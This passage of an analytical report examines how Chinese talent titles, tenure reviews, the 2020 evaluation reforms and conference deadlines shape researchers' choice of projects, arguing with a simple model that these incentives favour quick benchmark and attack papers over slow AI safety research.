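His contract runs out when he is 33, well before he reaches any of the age limits. Suppose that in his first month he starts a five-year study of whether a method for keeping models honest still works on more capable ones. He would finish in September 2031, leaving a year to write the paper, get it through review and then apply for tenure. ICML takes submissions in January and makes its decisions in the spring. If ICML rejected the paper, he would probably have no time to try another conference.

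The grants do little to help with this. If he wins a class C grant on his first attempt, the money runs out nine months before the study ends. If he wins on his second, the grant covers the end of the study but starts more than two years into the contract.

In practice he wouldn't rely on a single study. He could publish smaller results from the long project as it progressed, or run it next to several short ones. A postdoctoral post before the contract would also give him extra time, though it would use up some of the years before the age limits. Slow work is therefore still possible under these deadlines, but it is a poor choice as the only project of someone who has not yet been promoted.

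A new rule gives the strongest candidates a realistic chance at the top title much earlier. In 2026 the Foundation began to review men under 35 and women under 38 separately for class A, and to give the winners stable support over a longer period. The rule is in *2026 年国家自然科学基金项目申请新政策新要求*, a list of the year's changes that Northwest A&F University hosts. Applicants need not yet work in China, as long as they have a contract or a letter of intent from a university there. Someone who wins at 34 could then take on a problem that needs many years of work, but must first build a record good enough for the country's most prestigious young-scientist award within about seven years of the doctorate.

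### Do titles change what people publish?

Title holders tend to publish more than other academics. This is weak evidence that titles increase output, because reviewers choose people who have already published a lot and would probably have stayed productive without a title.

Comparing the same people before and after they win reduces this problem but adds another, because scientists are most likely to apply and win just after an unusually good few years. Their output would then tend to fall back towards its normal level even if the title had no effect. Output could also drop because winners no longer need to publish quickly and turn to harder problems, or because they take on more committee work, and researchers can't distinguish these explanations by counting papers.

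A better test would compare people who barely won with people who barely lost, since the two groups should be similar in ability. The Foundation's final panels create such groups every year. But if provincial schemes like Hunan's also give many of the losers money and a title, the comparison will underestimate the effect of the national award.

The Young Thousand Talents programme recruited young scientists from abroad, much as the overseas Youqing does now. In one of the more careful studies, published in *Science* in January 2023, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang compared scientists who returned to China under the programme with peers who stayed overseas. The recruits were strong scientists but generally not the very best of their generation, and after returning they published more than their peers. The researchers attributed the higher output mainly to larger teams and more funding.

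This is fairly good evidence that the package of support raises output, but weaker evidence that the title itself does, because the scientists received the money, team and title together. Selection could also explain part of the gap, if the scientists who chose to return were those who expected to gain most from having their own large group. The study measured publications, so it doesn't show whether a title makes people choose slower or riskier problems, which matters more for safety research.

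### Attempts to give people more time

The government has tried to make titles matter less. In December 2020, the Ministry of Education told universities that titles are not permanent, and that they should not simply pay people according to their titles or require a title for promotion. Progress has been slow, and in July 2026 Wu reported that universities were still working on removing "hats" over the summer.

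Some universities have lengthened the contract instead. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has set up an institute, the 思源研究院, that offers ten-year contracts. Tsinghua's 笃实计划 (roughly, "steadfast plan") gives young academics in basic research stable support for up to nine years, with no hard targets for papers or projects. Wu describes each scheme in one sentence and doesn't say how many places it has or what happens when the contract or support ends.

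With nine years, the man in the timeline would finish his five-year study with four years left, enough to publish it properly or to recover if it failed. Safety researchers could benefit only if their work counts as basic research. This seems more likely for a theory of how models form goals than for a test of a commercial chatbot.

But the titles would still have age limits. He would be 36 at the end of a nine-year term, too old for class C and with one or two chances left at class B. A Tsinghua academic who wants a title therefore still has a reason to publish steadily, even if the university has stopped asking for it.

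The Foundation has also set aside some money for risky work. According to 环球网, its 2026 guide continues a pilot for major projects on which reviewers disagree and a programme for original research that the Foundation expects to be high in both risk and value. These grants could pay for a slow project, but they do not extend the researcher's contract.

### Tongji's overhaul of tenure

By contrast, Tongji's personnel office announced on 31 July 2026 that the university would no longer sign long-term employment agreements and would manage academic posts through periodic reviews. Caixin reports in *“长聘”不稳了？* (2026) that the rules cover staff who already had tenure and people who joined years ago on the old permanent terms. Tenured staff make up more than a third of Tongji's academics. The notice caused such a stir that it is now behind the university's login page.

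The effect depends on which kind of post someone holds. China Newsweek describes three.

- Academics on the old terms, who can rise from lecturer to professor without an up-or-out deadline, have a review every three years. A professor in this group, whom the magazine calls Guan Qing, said that one failed review would not cost them their job or rank unless they had done something seriously wrong.
- Pre-tenure academics also have a review every three years, and must leave if they have not won a tenured post after six. Guan said that they are under the most pressure.
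- Tenured academics have a full review every six years and a mid-term review every three. Tongji's 2019 rules had set one review every five years, so the full reviews are now slightly further apart, but staff have to account for their work more often.

Anyone who fails may lose part of their allowance or bonus, be moved to another kind of job or a lower grade, or have their contract renewed only conditionally or not at all. The magazine lists these penalties for all three groups together, so it is unclear how readily Tongji would dismiss a tenured professor.

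Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Times Higher Education's *‘An earthquake in Chinese academia’* (2026) describes Tongji as abolishing tenure. *Beijing News* reports that Tongji will add no new tenured posts, and concludes that the tenure system there may fade away. Guo (郭, 2026), of Renmin University, thinks in *从同济“不再签长聘协议”说起* that "abolished" is too simple, because Tongji's job advertisements for 2026 still include tenured professors and associate professors. Several Tongji academics told China Newsweek that much of the notice only put existing practice in writing, and staff at universities in Beijing and Zhejiang described similar reviews every three to six years. Tongji therefore still has tenured posts, but they are less secure than the word "tenure" suggests.

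Critics mainly fear that the reviews will push senior academics towards quick results as well. Guan said that if the university demanded a fixed number of papers and projects within six years, some people would choose quick work and give up long, risky topics. *Beijing News* argues that tenure exists to prevent this. In its view, academics go through a harsh selection so that those who pass can choose their own direction, and frequent reviews tied to pay take that freedom away. Lü added that other universities may copy Tongji's model because it is so prominent, and Chau (2026) also expects imitators in *If China ends tenure, will its research excellence suffer?*

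One counterargument is that job security can be abused. *取消“长聘”背后的深层难题* (2026), a commentary by Zhejiang Xuanchuan (浙江宣传), an official outlet in Zhejiang province, says some academics stop working once they have a senior title and hold posts that more productive young colleagues need. It attributes the problem to a minority and gives no figures. The commentary supports Tongji's aim but warns against judging long-term work by short-term output, and recommends long review cycles and exemptions for people in basic research.

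Guo looks to American practice for a middle position. Georgia's public universities review tenured staff every five years, so tenure and regular review can coexist. The American Association of University Professors accepts reviews that help academics develop, but objects to making professors prove every few years that they deserve to stay. By that standard, the six-year cycle matters less than what Tongji counts and what it does to people who fail. Guo thinks it is too early to judge, and would wait a few years to see whether senior academics can still pursue long-term research in peace.

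Tongji's tenured staff might still be freer than its new recruits, if the reviews are as mild as Guan expects for people on the old terms. But the change weakens one of the best reasons to put off a slow project until after promotion. If the man in the timeline won tenure at Tongji at 33, he would have a mid-term review at 36 and a full review at 39. Even if he began his five-year study on the day of his promotion, he would have no final result by the mid-term review.

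## What did the 2020 reform order, and what did universities do?

Whether Tongji's new reviews discourage slow work depends largely on what the reviewers count. Since 2018, the central government has been trying to change what universities count, but it has been much firmer about cash bonuses than about publication requirements for doctoral students and junior academics.

### The campaign against the "four onlys"

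In July 2018, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *关于深化项目评审、人才评价、机构评估改革的意见* (2018), a set of opinions on reforming how research projects, scientists and institutions are evaluated. The offices asked evaluators to pay more attention to quality and contribution. Later that year, five bodies, including the education and science ministries, told universities and research institutes to end the "four onlys" (四唯), which meant judging people only by their papers, academic ranks, degrees and awards. For universities, the Education Ministry added talent titles to this list. On 22 November, Zhejiang University's policy digest included the campaign among its main news.

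*China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) reports that the campaign brought no significant change to the system and that universities kept using SCI indicators heavily. Some officials had issued documents against the indicators while others ran programmes that relied on them.

Early in the pandemic, Chinese researchers published findings on the new coronavirus in international journals, including evidence that it spread between people. Shu and colleagues write that local health workers learned of that evidence from a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and that critics blamed the rush to publish abroad for delays in controlling the disease. They think the resulting public anger triggered the two documents of February 2020.

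The Education Ministry's *破除高等学校论文“SCI 至上” 树立正确评价导向* (2020), an interview published that month, gives other reasons, including instructions from Xi Jinping and complaints about the evaluation system, and does not mention the pandemic. The accounts are compatible, because officials had been promising change since 2018 and the anger may only have made them act sooner.

### What the ministries told universities to stop

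The document that matters most to universities is the Education and Science ministries' *关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用 树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (2020), dated 18 February. Its ten points concern "SCI indicators", which cover the number of SCI papers, citations, highly cited papers, impact factors and rankings in Essential Science Indicators (ESI), a related citation database. The ministries complained that some institutions had come to treat SCI papers as the basic purpose of research.

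Under the 2020 reform order, papers count as the main form of output for basic research, but evaluators should judge each paper's originality and value and stop "judging a paper by its journal" (以刊评文). For applied research, they should look mainly at practical results and may not rely on papers alone. For defence research and work on bringing inventions to market, they should normally not consider papers.

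The ministries also asked for fewer evaluations, more careful expert review and application forms without SCI indicators. Universities were to stop publishing or citing rankings built on SCI papers or ESI. The wording on individual decisions varies a good deal.

| Decision | What the ministries asked | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources | No direct link to SCI indicators | "Must not" (不得) |
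| Rewarding people and departments | An end to rewards based directly on SCI indicators | "Must abolish" (要取消) |
| Hiring | No use of SCI indicators as a precondition | "Do not" (不) |
| Promotion | No use of them as the direct basis for a decision | "Do not" (不) |
| Targets for staff and departments | No required number of SCI papers | "Should not" (不宜) |
| Graduation and degrees | No condition based on the number of SCI papers or impact factors | "Should not" (不宜) |

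The Education Ministry said in its interview that "must not" is an outright ban, which it kept for practices that encourage people to chase rewards. It said "should not" gives universities some discretion, because they are at different stages of development and their disciplines have different needs. The weakest wording covers targets for staff and conditions for degrees, the rules most likely to affect what a pre-tenure academic or a doctoral student works on.

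For degrees, the ministry opposed rigid publication requirements set by a whole university, but it thought supervisors and departments in some basic disciplines could reasonably set their own as part of a student's training. This leaves computer science faculties a lot of room. USTC's requirements apply to one division of the university, and the Harbin Institute of Technology's apply to its computing faculty. It is debatable whether computing is a "basic discipline" in the ministry's sense, but a faculty that thinks it is can keep its list. Changchun's compulsory SCI paper is harder to defend, though it goes against official advice rather than breaking a ban.

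In the February document, the two ministries told universities in the Double First-Class programme, especially those directly under the Education Ministry, to revise their rules and report by 31 July 2020. Other universities only had to follow the document in light of their own circumstances. The Education Ministry promised inspections. If a university refused to correct serious problems, the ministry could summon its leaders, criticise the university publicly and hold the leaders responsible. The ministry wanted to end the supremacy of the SCI, but it warned that papers would still count and encouraged academics to publish good ones.

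### What changed in state research funding

A day earlier, the Science Ministry had issued *关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）* (2020), a list of 27 measures for national research projects, laboratories, central research institutes, science prizes and a talent programme. They mainly govern the state's own funding and assessment, so they affect academics more through grants than through university promotion rules.

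Evaluators of applied projects are not allowed to ask researchers to report their papers. They should judge results such as new products, software, scientific data and technical reports. Papers still matter for basic research, but evaluators are not allowed to use the number of papers or the journals' impact factors as scoring criteria.

The Science Ministry also lets evaluators give extra weight to outstanding results. The weight can rise to 10% for a result with some academic influence or practical effect, and to 30% for one with major influence that drives innovation in its field. It can reach 50% only if the result is already in use and has contributed substantially to the economy, society or national security. An important theory without an application can therefore get at most 30%.

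Under the reform, researchers can charge publication fees to a national project only for their representative works and for papers in certain approved venues. If a fee exceeds 20,000 yuan (about 2,900 dollars at the time), their institution's academic committee must first agree that the paper needs to be published in that venue. Journals with poor management or reputations go on a blacklist, and researchers cannot charge those journals' fees to a project.

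The ministry's measures ban bonuses more broadly than the order to universities does. Institutions may not tie bonuses to the number of papers or to impact factors, whichever index covers the papers, so a bonus for every Class A paper would also break the rule. The penalties are fairly mild and do not threaten the research grants themselves. The ministry can summon or criticise an institution, order it to change, and stop it from using national project money for publication fees until it does. The ministry called the measures a trial and promised to evaluate them after a year.

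### How representative works are judged

Both February documents recommend judging people by representative works, a small number of outputs that the candidate chooses and experts assess. The Science Ministry set upper limits but allowed some exceptions.

| What evaluators assess | Most papers they should consider |
|---|---|
| Basic research project | 5 |
| Entry for the national Natural Science Award | 5 |
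| Young or mid-career scientist in the talent programme | 5 |
| Research team in the talent programme | 10 |
| National or state key laboratory | 20 per evaluation period |
| Central institute for basic research | 40 per evaluation period |

The experts consider what each paper contributes, how it bears on the project or award in question, and what the candidate did on it. Someone with six papers can compete with someone who has forty, because the committee reads at most five from each. Candidates may also submit fewer than five, so someone could in principle submit one excellent paper that took five years.

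But publishing a lot still helps. If each of the forty papers has a one in ten chance of being outstanding, the more prolific candidate can expect to have about four outstanding papers to submit. The other candidate can expect to match that only if each of the six has about a two in three chance. A slow project can meet that standard, but the researcher has to take the risk before knowing whether it will.

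The method also depends on evaluators reading the papers. If they look only at the names of five conferences, they are still counting venues, just fewer of them. The China Association for Science and Technology's 2026 decision on NeurIPS papers shows that venue can still matter more than content.

### Why conference rankings survived

The SCI indexes journals, and the two ministries' order to universities named only journals and SCI indicators, not conferences. A computing school that replaced "one SCI paper" with "one Class A paper" in its degree rules would therefore comply with the wording on degrees while still judging students by where they publish. A strict reader could object that judging a paper by its conference is much the same shortcut as judging it by its journal.

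The Science Ministry went further and officially recognized papers presented at leading conferences. It encourages three kinds of "high-quality paper": papers in Chinese journals with international influence, papers in top or important international journals, and papers presented at top conferences in China or abroad. Evaluators may treat research in these papers as a high-quality result. Each institution's academic committee decides which journals and conferences qualify, and the ministry told committees to keep the selection small.

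In computer science, such a committee can turn to the CCF list, which was already ten years old. The ministry does not mention the list, and committees can choose differently. They could be more generous than the CCF, since the ministry refers to any paper "presented" at a conference. But the list's Class A is the obvious starting point because it is short and familiar.

The ministry wants at least a third of representative papers to come from Chinese journals, which means at least two out of five. This makes conferences less attractive, because an AI researcher who followed this rule could list at most three Class A conference papers.

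These rules give a reason to expect that conference rankings became more important after 2020, but do not show that they did. The rankings were already well established by then, so the safer conclusion is that the reform left them largely alone while discouraging the main alternative.

### Later orders and pilots

In October 2020, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued *深化新时代教育评价改革总体方案* (2020), a plan for evaluation at every stage of education. It comes from a higher level than the February documents and targets a different list of five "onlys": exam scores, admission rates, diplomas, papers and talent titles.

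In university research, the plan forbids tying performance pay or bonuses to the number of papers or projects or the amount of grant money. Academics who have made a major theoretical or technical breakthrough can apply for senior posts without meeting a publication requirement. Universities should evaluate academics on representative works and try out longer review periods. National assessments of disciplines should give less weight to counts of papers, citations and prizes.

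The plan is also meant to reduce the practical value of talent titles. It bars universities and funders from requiring a title for a project, promotion or award, and it bars questions about titles on application forms. In assessments, an academic's past output counts for the university named on the paper, so a university gains less from hiring someone for an existing record. For doctoral students, the plan calls for better spot checks of theses but does not mention publication requirements.

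The plan allowed five to ten years for most of this and set 2035 as the date for a mature system, so the reform can be unfinished in 2026 and still be on schedule.

In December 2020, the Education Ministry told universities to apply the same principles to the humanities and social sciences and to report by the end of May 2021. In July 2021, the State Council's General Office issued *关于完善科技成果评价机制的指导意见* (2021), which asked evaluators to consider the quality and practical value of research results and to involve outside bodies. Shu and colleagues thought this document mostly repeated earlier ones and still offered no detailed replacement for the SCI.

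In September 2022, seven ministries and the Chinese Academy of Sciences acknowledged much the same problem in *关于开展科技人才评价改革试点的工作方案* (2022), their plan to pilot new ways of evaluating scientific talent. They wrote that institutions had done too little to set new standards after breaking with the old ones. The pilots began with 12 research institutes, nine universities or attached institutions, and six cities and provinces. Several of the institutions are important in computing, including Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology.

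The pilots divide researchers by the kind of work they do. Institutions should judge people in basic research on original results and high-quality papers, review them less often, and keep records of how responsibly reviewers behave. They should judge people in applied research on technical standards, working solutions and commercial use, and may not make papers, patents or grant money the main criteria. Each pilot was to run for two years and then be evaluated.

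By September 2026, the pilots covered 123 universities and research institutes under 12 government departments and localities. *科技部：在123家高校和科研院所开展科技人才评价改革试点* (刘 and 操, 2026) reports this figure from a press conference by the science minister, Yin Hejun, but gives no results. The pilots may not have grown sixfold from the first 21 institutions, because the 123 may include institutions that localities chose under the original 2022 plan. That plan names six supervising departments and six localities, which also add up to 12.

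Change has been slow even in some leading cities. In November 2025, China Daily reported that Shanghai would start evaluating academics by their representative achievements and over longer periods, two ideas that were already in the national plan of October 2020. The head of the city's education commission said that longer periods would let young academics concentrate on original, high-risk research.

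The State Council's latest education plan, *教育发展“十五五”规划* (2026), runs to 2030. Xinhua lists further evaluation reform among the plan's six areas of general reform. The plan also calls for a new round of the Double First-Class programme, with standards set by China, and for separate ways of evaluating academic and professional postgraduates. The new standards could matter a great deal because universities have strong reasons to pursue whatever the programme rewards. Shu and colleagues criticised the earlier rounds for relying on ESI. If the next round uses fewer citation measures, universities will have less reason to pass publication targets down to their staff.

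### What changed after 2020

The two ministries set out general principles and left provincial departments to design the new system. Shu and colleagues found that during the first year, the science and technology departments in 16 of the 31 provincial-level regions issued their own documents, while the other regions only forwarded the national ones. None of the 16 documents offered an alternative to the SCI. The researchers think this was predictable, because local officials are used to carrying out orders and could hardly design a new evaluation system in a few months.

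The measures that Fujian's science and technology department issued in April 2020 show what such a document could look like. They have the same title as the Science Ministry's measures, and the opening uses almost the same words, with provincial programmes in place of national ones.

The number of papers did not fall either. Shu and colleagues report that Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 papers indexed by the Web of Science in 2020. Shu and colleagues saw no change in publishing habits over the first 18 months.

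This is weak evidence that the reform failed. Many papers published in 2020 would have been under way before February, and the leading universities had until the end of July just to report on their new rules. China was also spending more on research and training more scientists, so output could have grown even if each person felt less pressure to publish. The ministries had also said they did not oppose publishing papers. A better test would be whether hiring and promotion committees began to choose different people, which a national total cannot show.

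The same study says universities got around the ban on cash rewards by giving each SCI paper a score, then converting the scores into salary at the end of the year. This would keep most of the old incentive in place. But the study's source for this claim is the 2017 work by Quan and colleagues on cash rewards, published three years before the ban. That work shows that such schemes existed and could continue under the new rules, but not that universities adopted them in response.

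Shu and colleagues expected the limits on publication fees to have a larger effect. Chinese institutions produced 89,165 open-access papers in 2018, at an estimated cost of 165 million dollars, or about 1,850 dollars each. Between 58,769 and 83,961 of them appeared in journals outside the top quarter of the two main rankings. The researchers calculated that losing these papers would reduce the world's open-access papers by 14 to 20%. This is probably too high as a forecast, because the limits apply only to money from national projects, and authors can still use that money to pay the fees for any paper they submit as a representative work.

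The study concludes that the reform looked more like an effort to calm public anger than the start of a major change. That judgement was reasonable for the first two years, but it came before the talent pilots began.

The habit of judging papers by their journal survived longer. *学术评价与期刊分级*, a 2023 presentation by a Sichuan University librarian, described it as the main method of academic evaluation in China, three years after the ministries had told universities to abandon it. The slides reflect one librarian's view, but they come from a university library, where academics go for practical advice on publishing.

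*已然破“四唯”，且看如何立新标* (2026), an article in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, is more hopeful. In 2023, the newspaper's reporters had found that most people agreed on dropping the four onlys but were unsure what should replace them. In the 2026 article, they described four institutions with new evaluation methods. At the Institute of Process Engineering in Beijing, Sun Zhi leads a group of several dozen people who recycle lithium batteries. The group had published little more than ten papers in three years, but companies were using its technology and it had won several national projects. The institute assesses technology development separately from basic research and does not count papers for it.

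These cases show that the new methods can work, but not how often they do. The reporters chose success stories, none of them from an AI or computer science department, and wrote that the reform was far from complete.

*Guangming Daily* also reports that Tsinghua and other universities have dropped fixed publication requirements for doctoral students. Tsinghua did so in 2019, before the February documents. Its computing committee adopted its own list of venues a few months later, so venues still mattered after the university-wide requirement ended.

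The national figures from Shu and colleagues do not separate computer science from other fields, so the best evidence for computing is the rules that departments publish. The rules at USTC, Changchun and the Beijing Institute of Technology are not a representative sample, but they show that years after the reform began, computing departments could still count ranked papers and even raise the number, as USTC did.

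### Should experts replace counts?

Defenders of counts can still argue that expert review risks favouritism. Shu and colleagues add that careful review takes a lot of time and money. A committee that has to assess hundreds of people may go back to counting just to finish.

Reformers have tried to address both points. The Education and Science ministries told reviewers to withdraw from cases where they have an interest and proposed a system for tracking reviewers' reputations. They also asked for fewer evaluations, so that experts would have time to read. Rules from 2019 had already banned favouritism in evaluations and promotion votes. According to China Daily, those rules were partly aimed at "scholar-tyrants", powerful experts who discriminate against young people outside their own circles.

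Such rules can deal with obvious conflicts of interest, like a reviewer assessing a former student, but they are less useful against a general expectation that colleagues will return favours. This problem may be worst in small fields, where the people best able to judge a candidate's work are also the most likely to know the candidate.

Westlake University in Hangzhou gets around this by sending its tenure cases to specialists around the world. According to *Guangming Daily*, Cai Shang, a biologist there, set out to study whether bacteria inside tumours help breast cancer to spread, an idea that many colleagues doubted. Cai had almost no results for the first few years. In the fifth, the group found that the bacteria play a key part, and this result carried great weight in Cai's tenure review. The case doesn't show how the system would treat a researcher who spent five years on an equally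 bold idea and found nothing.

Counting Class A papers also lets a university draw on outside experts' judgment with little effort of its own. The major AI conferences use reviewers from many countries and hide authors' names from them, which makes it harder for a well-connected professor to arrange a favourable decision. This is probably the best argument for using the CCF list. But the reviewers judge only whether a paper is good enough to accept, not how much a candidate contributed to it or whether the candidate is right to spend years on a difficult problem.

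People can also manipulate counts, even without friends on a committee. In 2020, 490 of the 2,061 retracted papers in the Web of Science came from China, according to Shu and colleagues, who link fake peer review and companies that sell papers to the pressure to publish. These figures do not prove that evaluation rules caused the misconduct. China's share of retractions, 24%, was close to its share of the world's papers, which the researchers put at "almost one fourth".

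Chen and Zhang (陈 and 张, 2020) argue in *科技评价走出“破”与“立”困局的思考与建议* for limited use of indicators alongside expert judgement. They think replacing the old standards is much harder than attacking them. A promotion committee could follow their advice by using publication records to check that a candidate is active, then asking outside experts to read a few of the candidate's works before deciding.

This would be harder for doctoral degrees, because universities award so many. But outside experts already review every thesis, so other computing schools could copy Zhejiang University of Technology's waiver for highly marked theses, perhaps requiring slightly lower marks, without recruiting more reviewers.

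## Why might these rules favour benchmark, dataset and attack papers?

Where a university still counts papers in ranked venues, students and junior academics have a reason to choose projects they can finish and publish before their next deadline. Benchmark, dataset and attack papers are often easier to finish and publish in time than other safety research. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in AI safety, so the argument for it relies on how each kind of project works and on studies of other sciences.

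In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research and peer review, applies their point to science. Even if nobody cheats, researchers may work on whatever gets a paper accepted and neglect difficult checking.

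### How the projects differ

A benchmark tests models that already exist, so a small team can write the questions, run the models and describe the results within a few months. An attack paper also starts from a finished model or safeguard. Datasets can take longer, but the time is predictable. If ten people each label 200 chatbot replies a day, they finish 50,000 in 25 working days. Extra staff can't speed up a study that has to wait for new generations of models. It is harder to say how long theory or interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations) will take, as some proofs take a week and others are never found.

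Predictability may matter even more than speed. A benchmark team will have scores to report almost regardless of how the models perform, and if every model gets full marks, the team can write harder questions. Attacks do fail, but researchers usually find out quickly, because they measure a success rate after each attempt and can drop a bad idea within days. An interpretability student may not know after a year whether an approach is wrong or just needs more time. Theorists have a similar problem, though they can often publish a proof of a special case.

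Computing needs give benchmark papers a less clear advantage, because they count mainly against long training studies. Putting 1,000 questions to 20 models produces 20,000 replies, which a university lab can manage. Comparing three training methods on four sizes of model, with five repeats of each, takes 60 training runs, and the largest models would use most of the budget. But theory needs hardly any computing, and interpretability research on small open models can be done with little.

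Group leaders also have to divide the work so that each student gets a paper, because under rules like USTC's one paper normally counts for only one student. A group that has built an English test of dangerous requests can give a second student the Chinese version and a third a version with images, and the three versions can share most of their code. A proof is much harder to divide. An interpretability project can be divided by model or by behaviour, but only once the method works.

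Conferences have tried to limit this kind of splitting. Under its 2026 rules, ICML treats everything an author submits that year as prior work, and papers on related topics must cite and discuss each other. Authors who break the rule risk having all their submissions rejected without review.

The review format probably helps benchmarks too. ICLR says its reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant, and that checking correctness can take a huge amount of work. Under its author guidelines, the main text can be at most nine pages, and reviewers don't have to read the appendices. A benchmark's main result fits in one table. A long proof or a detailed account of a model's internals may not fit in nine pages, and a reviewer who can't follow it may well vote against it. However, a reviewer can quickly dismiss yet another benchmark as unoriginal.

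The last difference is citations. Groups that use a benchmark or dataset normally cite it, and researchers who propose a safeguard cite the attacks they tested it against. A few of these papers receive a very large number of citations, though most benchmarks never become standard. Citations also come too late to help most doctoral students, whose degree requirements are based on where they publish. Citations matter more to academics competing for talent titles.

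*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) examined how scientists choose problems in biomedical chemistry. It concluded that riskier work doesn't seem to earn enough extra citations, on average, to make up for its failures. This is partly why unexpected findings that change a field are rare.

### A year of deadlines

The three main machine learning conferences, all in class A, take submissions one after another. The dates in the table come from ICLR's call for papers and ICML's website, except for the NeurIPS decision date, which comes from *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, a post by an anonymous forum user. The acceptance figures are the latest from ICLR (2026), ICML (2026) and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

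| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Accepted at the latest conference with figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 5,355 of 19,525 (27.4%), 2026 |
| ICML | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 6,552 of 24,661 (26.6%), 2026 |
| NeurIPS | Early May (2026) | 19 September (2025) | 5,290 of 21,575 (24.5%), main track, 2025 |

Suppose a student submits a benchmark paper to ICLR in September. If ICLR rejects it on 16 December, the student has 37 days to revise it for ICML. If ICML rejects it on 3 May, NeurIPS submissions close within days, if the conference keeps its usual deadline.

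Resubmitting a paper to ICLR after NeurIPS rejects it is harder. ICLR's abstract deadline was 18 September 2026, and it accepts neither placeholder abstracts nor papers under review elsewhere. If NeurIPS announced its decisions on 19 September, as it did in 2025, the student would miss the ICLR deadline by a day and have to wait for the ICML deadline in January.

Other class A conferences have deadlines that fall in some of the gaps. China University of Petroleum's calendar lists 2025 deadlines of 1 August for AAAI, 6 August for NDSS and 6 November for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The last two are security conferences, so researchers can submit attack papers to more venues than most work on theory or interpretability.

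In 2026, authors withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR before a decision, about a quarter of the total. A student who gets poor reviews in November can withdraw and submit elsewhere, although ICLR keeps withdrawn papers online with the authors' names. These withdrawals also make ICLR look more selective than it is for authors who stay. It accepted 27.4% of all valid submissions, but 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision.

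If each conference accepted papers at random at the rates in the table, a paper sent to all three in turn would have a 60% chance of getting into one within a year. Real papers differ in quality, so a weak one will probably fail everywhere, while a good one that was unlucky the first time has better odds than this. Luck still matters, and ICML's organisers warn that when review scores are noisy, authors may submit more borderline papers in the hope of a lucky result.

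A slow project can follow the same submission calendar once it has produced a paper. Its results may also hold up better after a rejection, because a theorem stays true, while a benchmark team may have to rerun its tests on newer models. But a slow project has less time left to resubmit, and each rejection adds a delay of about four months.

### Limits on the number of submissions

For its 2027 conference, ICLR has introduced a limit of 20 submissions per author, only one of which may lack an author qualified to review. To qualify, a person needs at least one accepted paper at a listed AI, language, vision or robotics venue. If an author exceeds either limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers, chosen at random.

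The one-paper limit applies to groups of newcomers. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified author. The organisers rejected a quarter of those without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Most Chinese doctoral students publish with a supervisor, so the one-paper limit will seldom affect them if the supervisor has published in machine learning before.

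ICLR's rule could affect some groups that write attack papers. Its list of qualifying venues leaves out all four main security conferences, so a group with ten papers at USENIX Security and none at a machine learning venue counts as new. The group's students could submit one paper together, or add a qualified colleague as an author. ICLR admits that the rule gives qualified researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they did not do, and asks people to report such offers. A student could also qualify by publishing in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but that paper would earn no credit under a degree rule that follows the CCF list.

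The 20-paper limit directly affects very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026 and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. But supervisors of very large groups now have to choose which papers to submit. ICLR hopes they will submit their most complete work. They might instead favour papers by students who need one to graduate, whose projects may be the quickest rather than the best.

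Other conferences set lower limits. According to *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025), IJCAI allowed eight papers per author in 2025 and KDD, a data mining conference, allowed seven. If enough conferences set such limits, researchers would have a limited number of submissions, and splitting a project into thin papers would become less attractive. A typical student who submits two or three papers a year would hardly notice. The first decisions under ICLR's new limits are due on 16 December 2026, so their effects are still unknown.

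### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the method of evaluation can change which project is the better choice. An academic has 36 months before a review, the same interval Tongji uses for its pre-tenure staff. A short project takes six months and has a 0.3 chance of producing an accepted paper, while a long one takes 18 months and has a 0.5 chance. Each project gets one try, and the results are independent.

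Six short projects, each with a 30% chance of producing a paper, average 1.8 papers and have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of producing at least one. Two long projects, each with a 50% chance, average 1.0 papers and have a 75% chance (1 − 0.5²) of producing at least one. If the university counts papers, the short projects are the better choice.

Suppose that reviewers look only at the academic's best paper and value a paper from a long project twice as much as one from a short project. The short projects are then worth 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 on average and the long ones 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the long projects now score higher. The table adds a mixed plan with one long project and three short ones.

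| Plan for 36 months | Average number of papers | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two | Average value of best paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six short projects | 1.8 | 88% | 58% | 0.88 |
| One long, three short | 1.4 | 83% | 44% | 1.33 |
| Two long projects | 1.0 | 75% | 25% | 1.50 |

USTC requires at least two outputs for a degree, and the short plan is more than twice as likely as the long one to meet such a requirement. The gap would be much smaller if only one paper were required. USTC's move from a minimum of one output to two may therefore have discouraged slow projects more than one would expect from a single extra output.

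The mixed plan looks like a sensible compromise. It lowers the chance of at least one paper by five percentage points but raises the value of the best one by half. Many academics probably do something like this, which is one reason not to expect the rules to drive out slow work completely.

The reversal still holds if the long paper is worth less than twice as much, as long as it is worth over about 18% more. If it is worth twice as much, the long project can have a lower chance of acceptance and still stay ahead, as long as that chance is above roughly 0.25.

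The model leaves out several things that could change the result.

- Review takes time. If a decision takes four months, projects that finish in month 36 come too late, which leaves five short projects or one long one. The chance of at least one paper is then 83% against 50%, and the value of the best paper 0.83 against 1.0.
- Authors can resubmit. A long project that finishes in month 18 could go to several more conferences before the review, so this helps the long plan.
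- Projects are not independent. Six benchmarks from one group may all fail for the same reason, such as reviewers tiring of the topic.
- Long projects often produce smaller papers on the way, and a rival group may publish the main result first.

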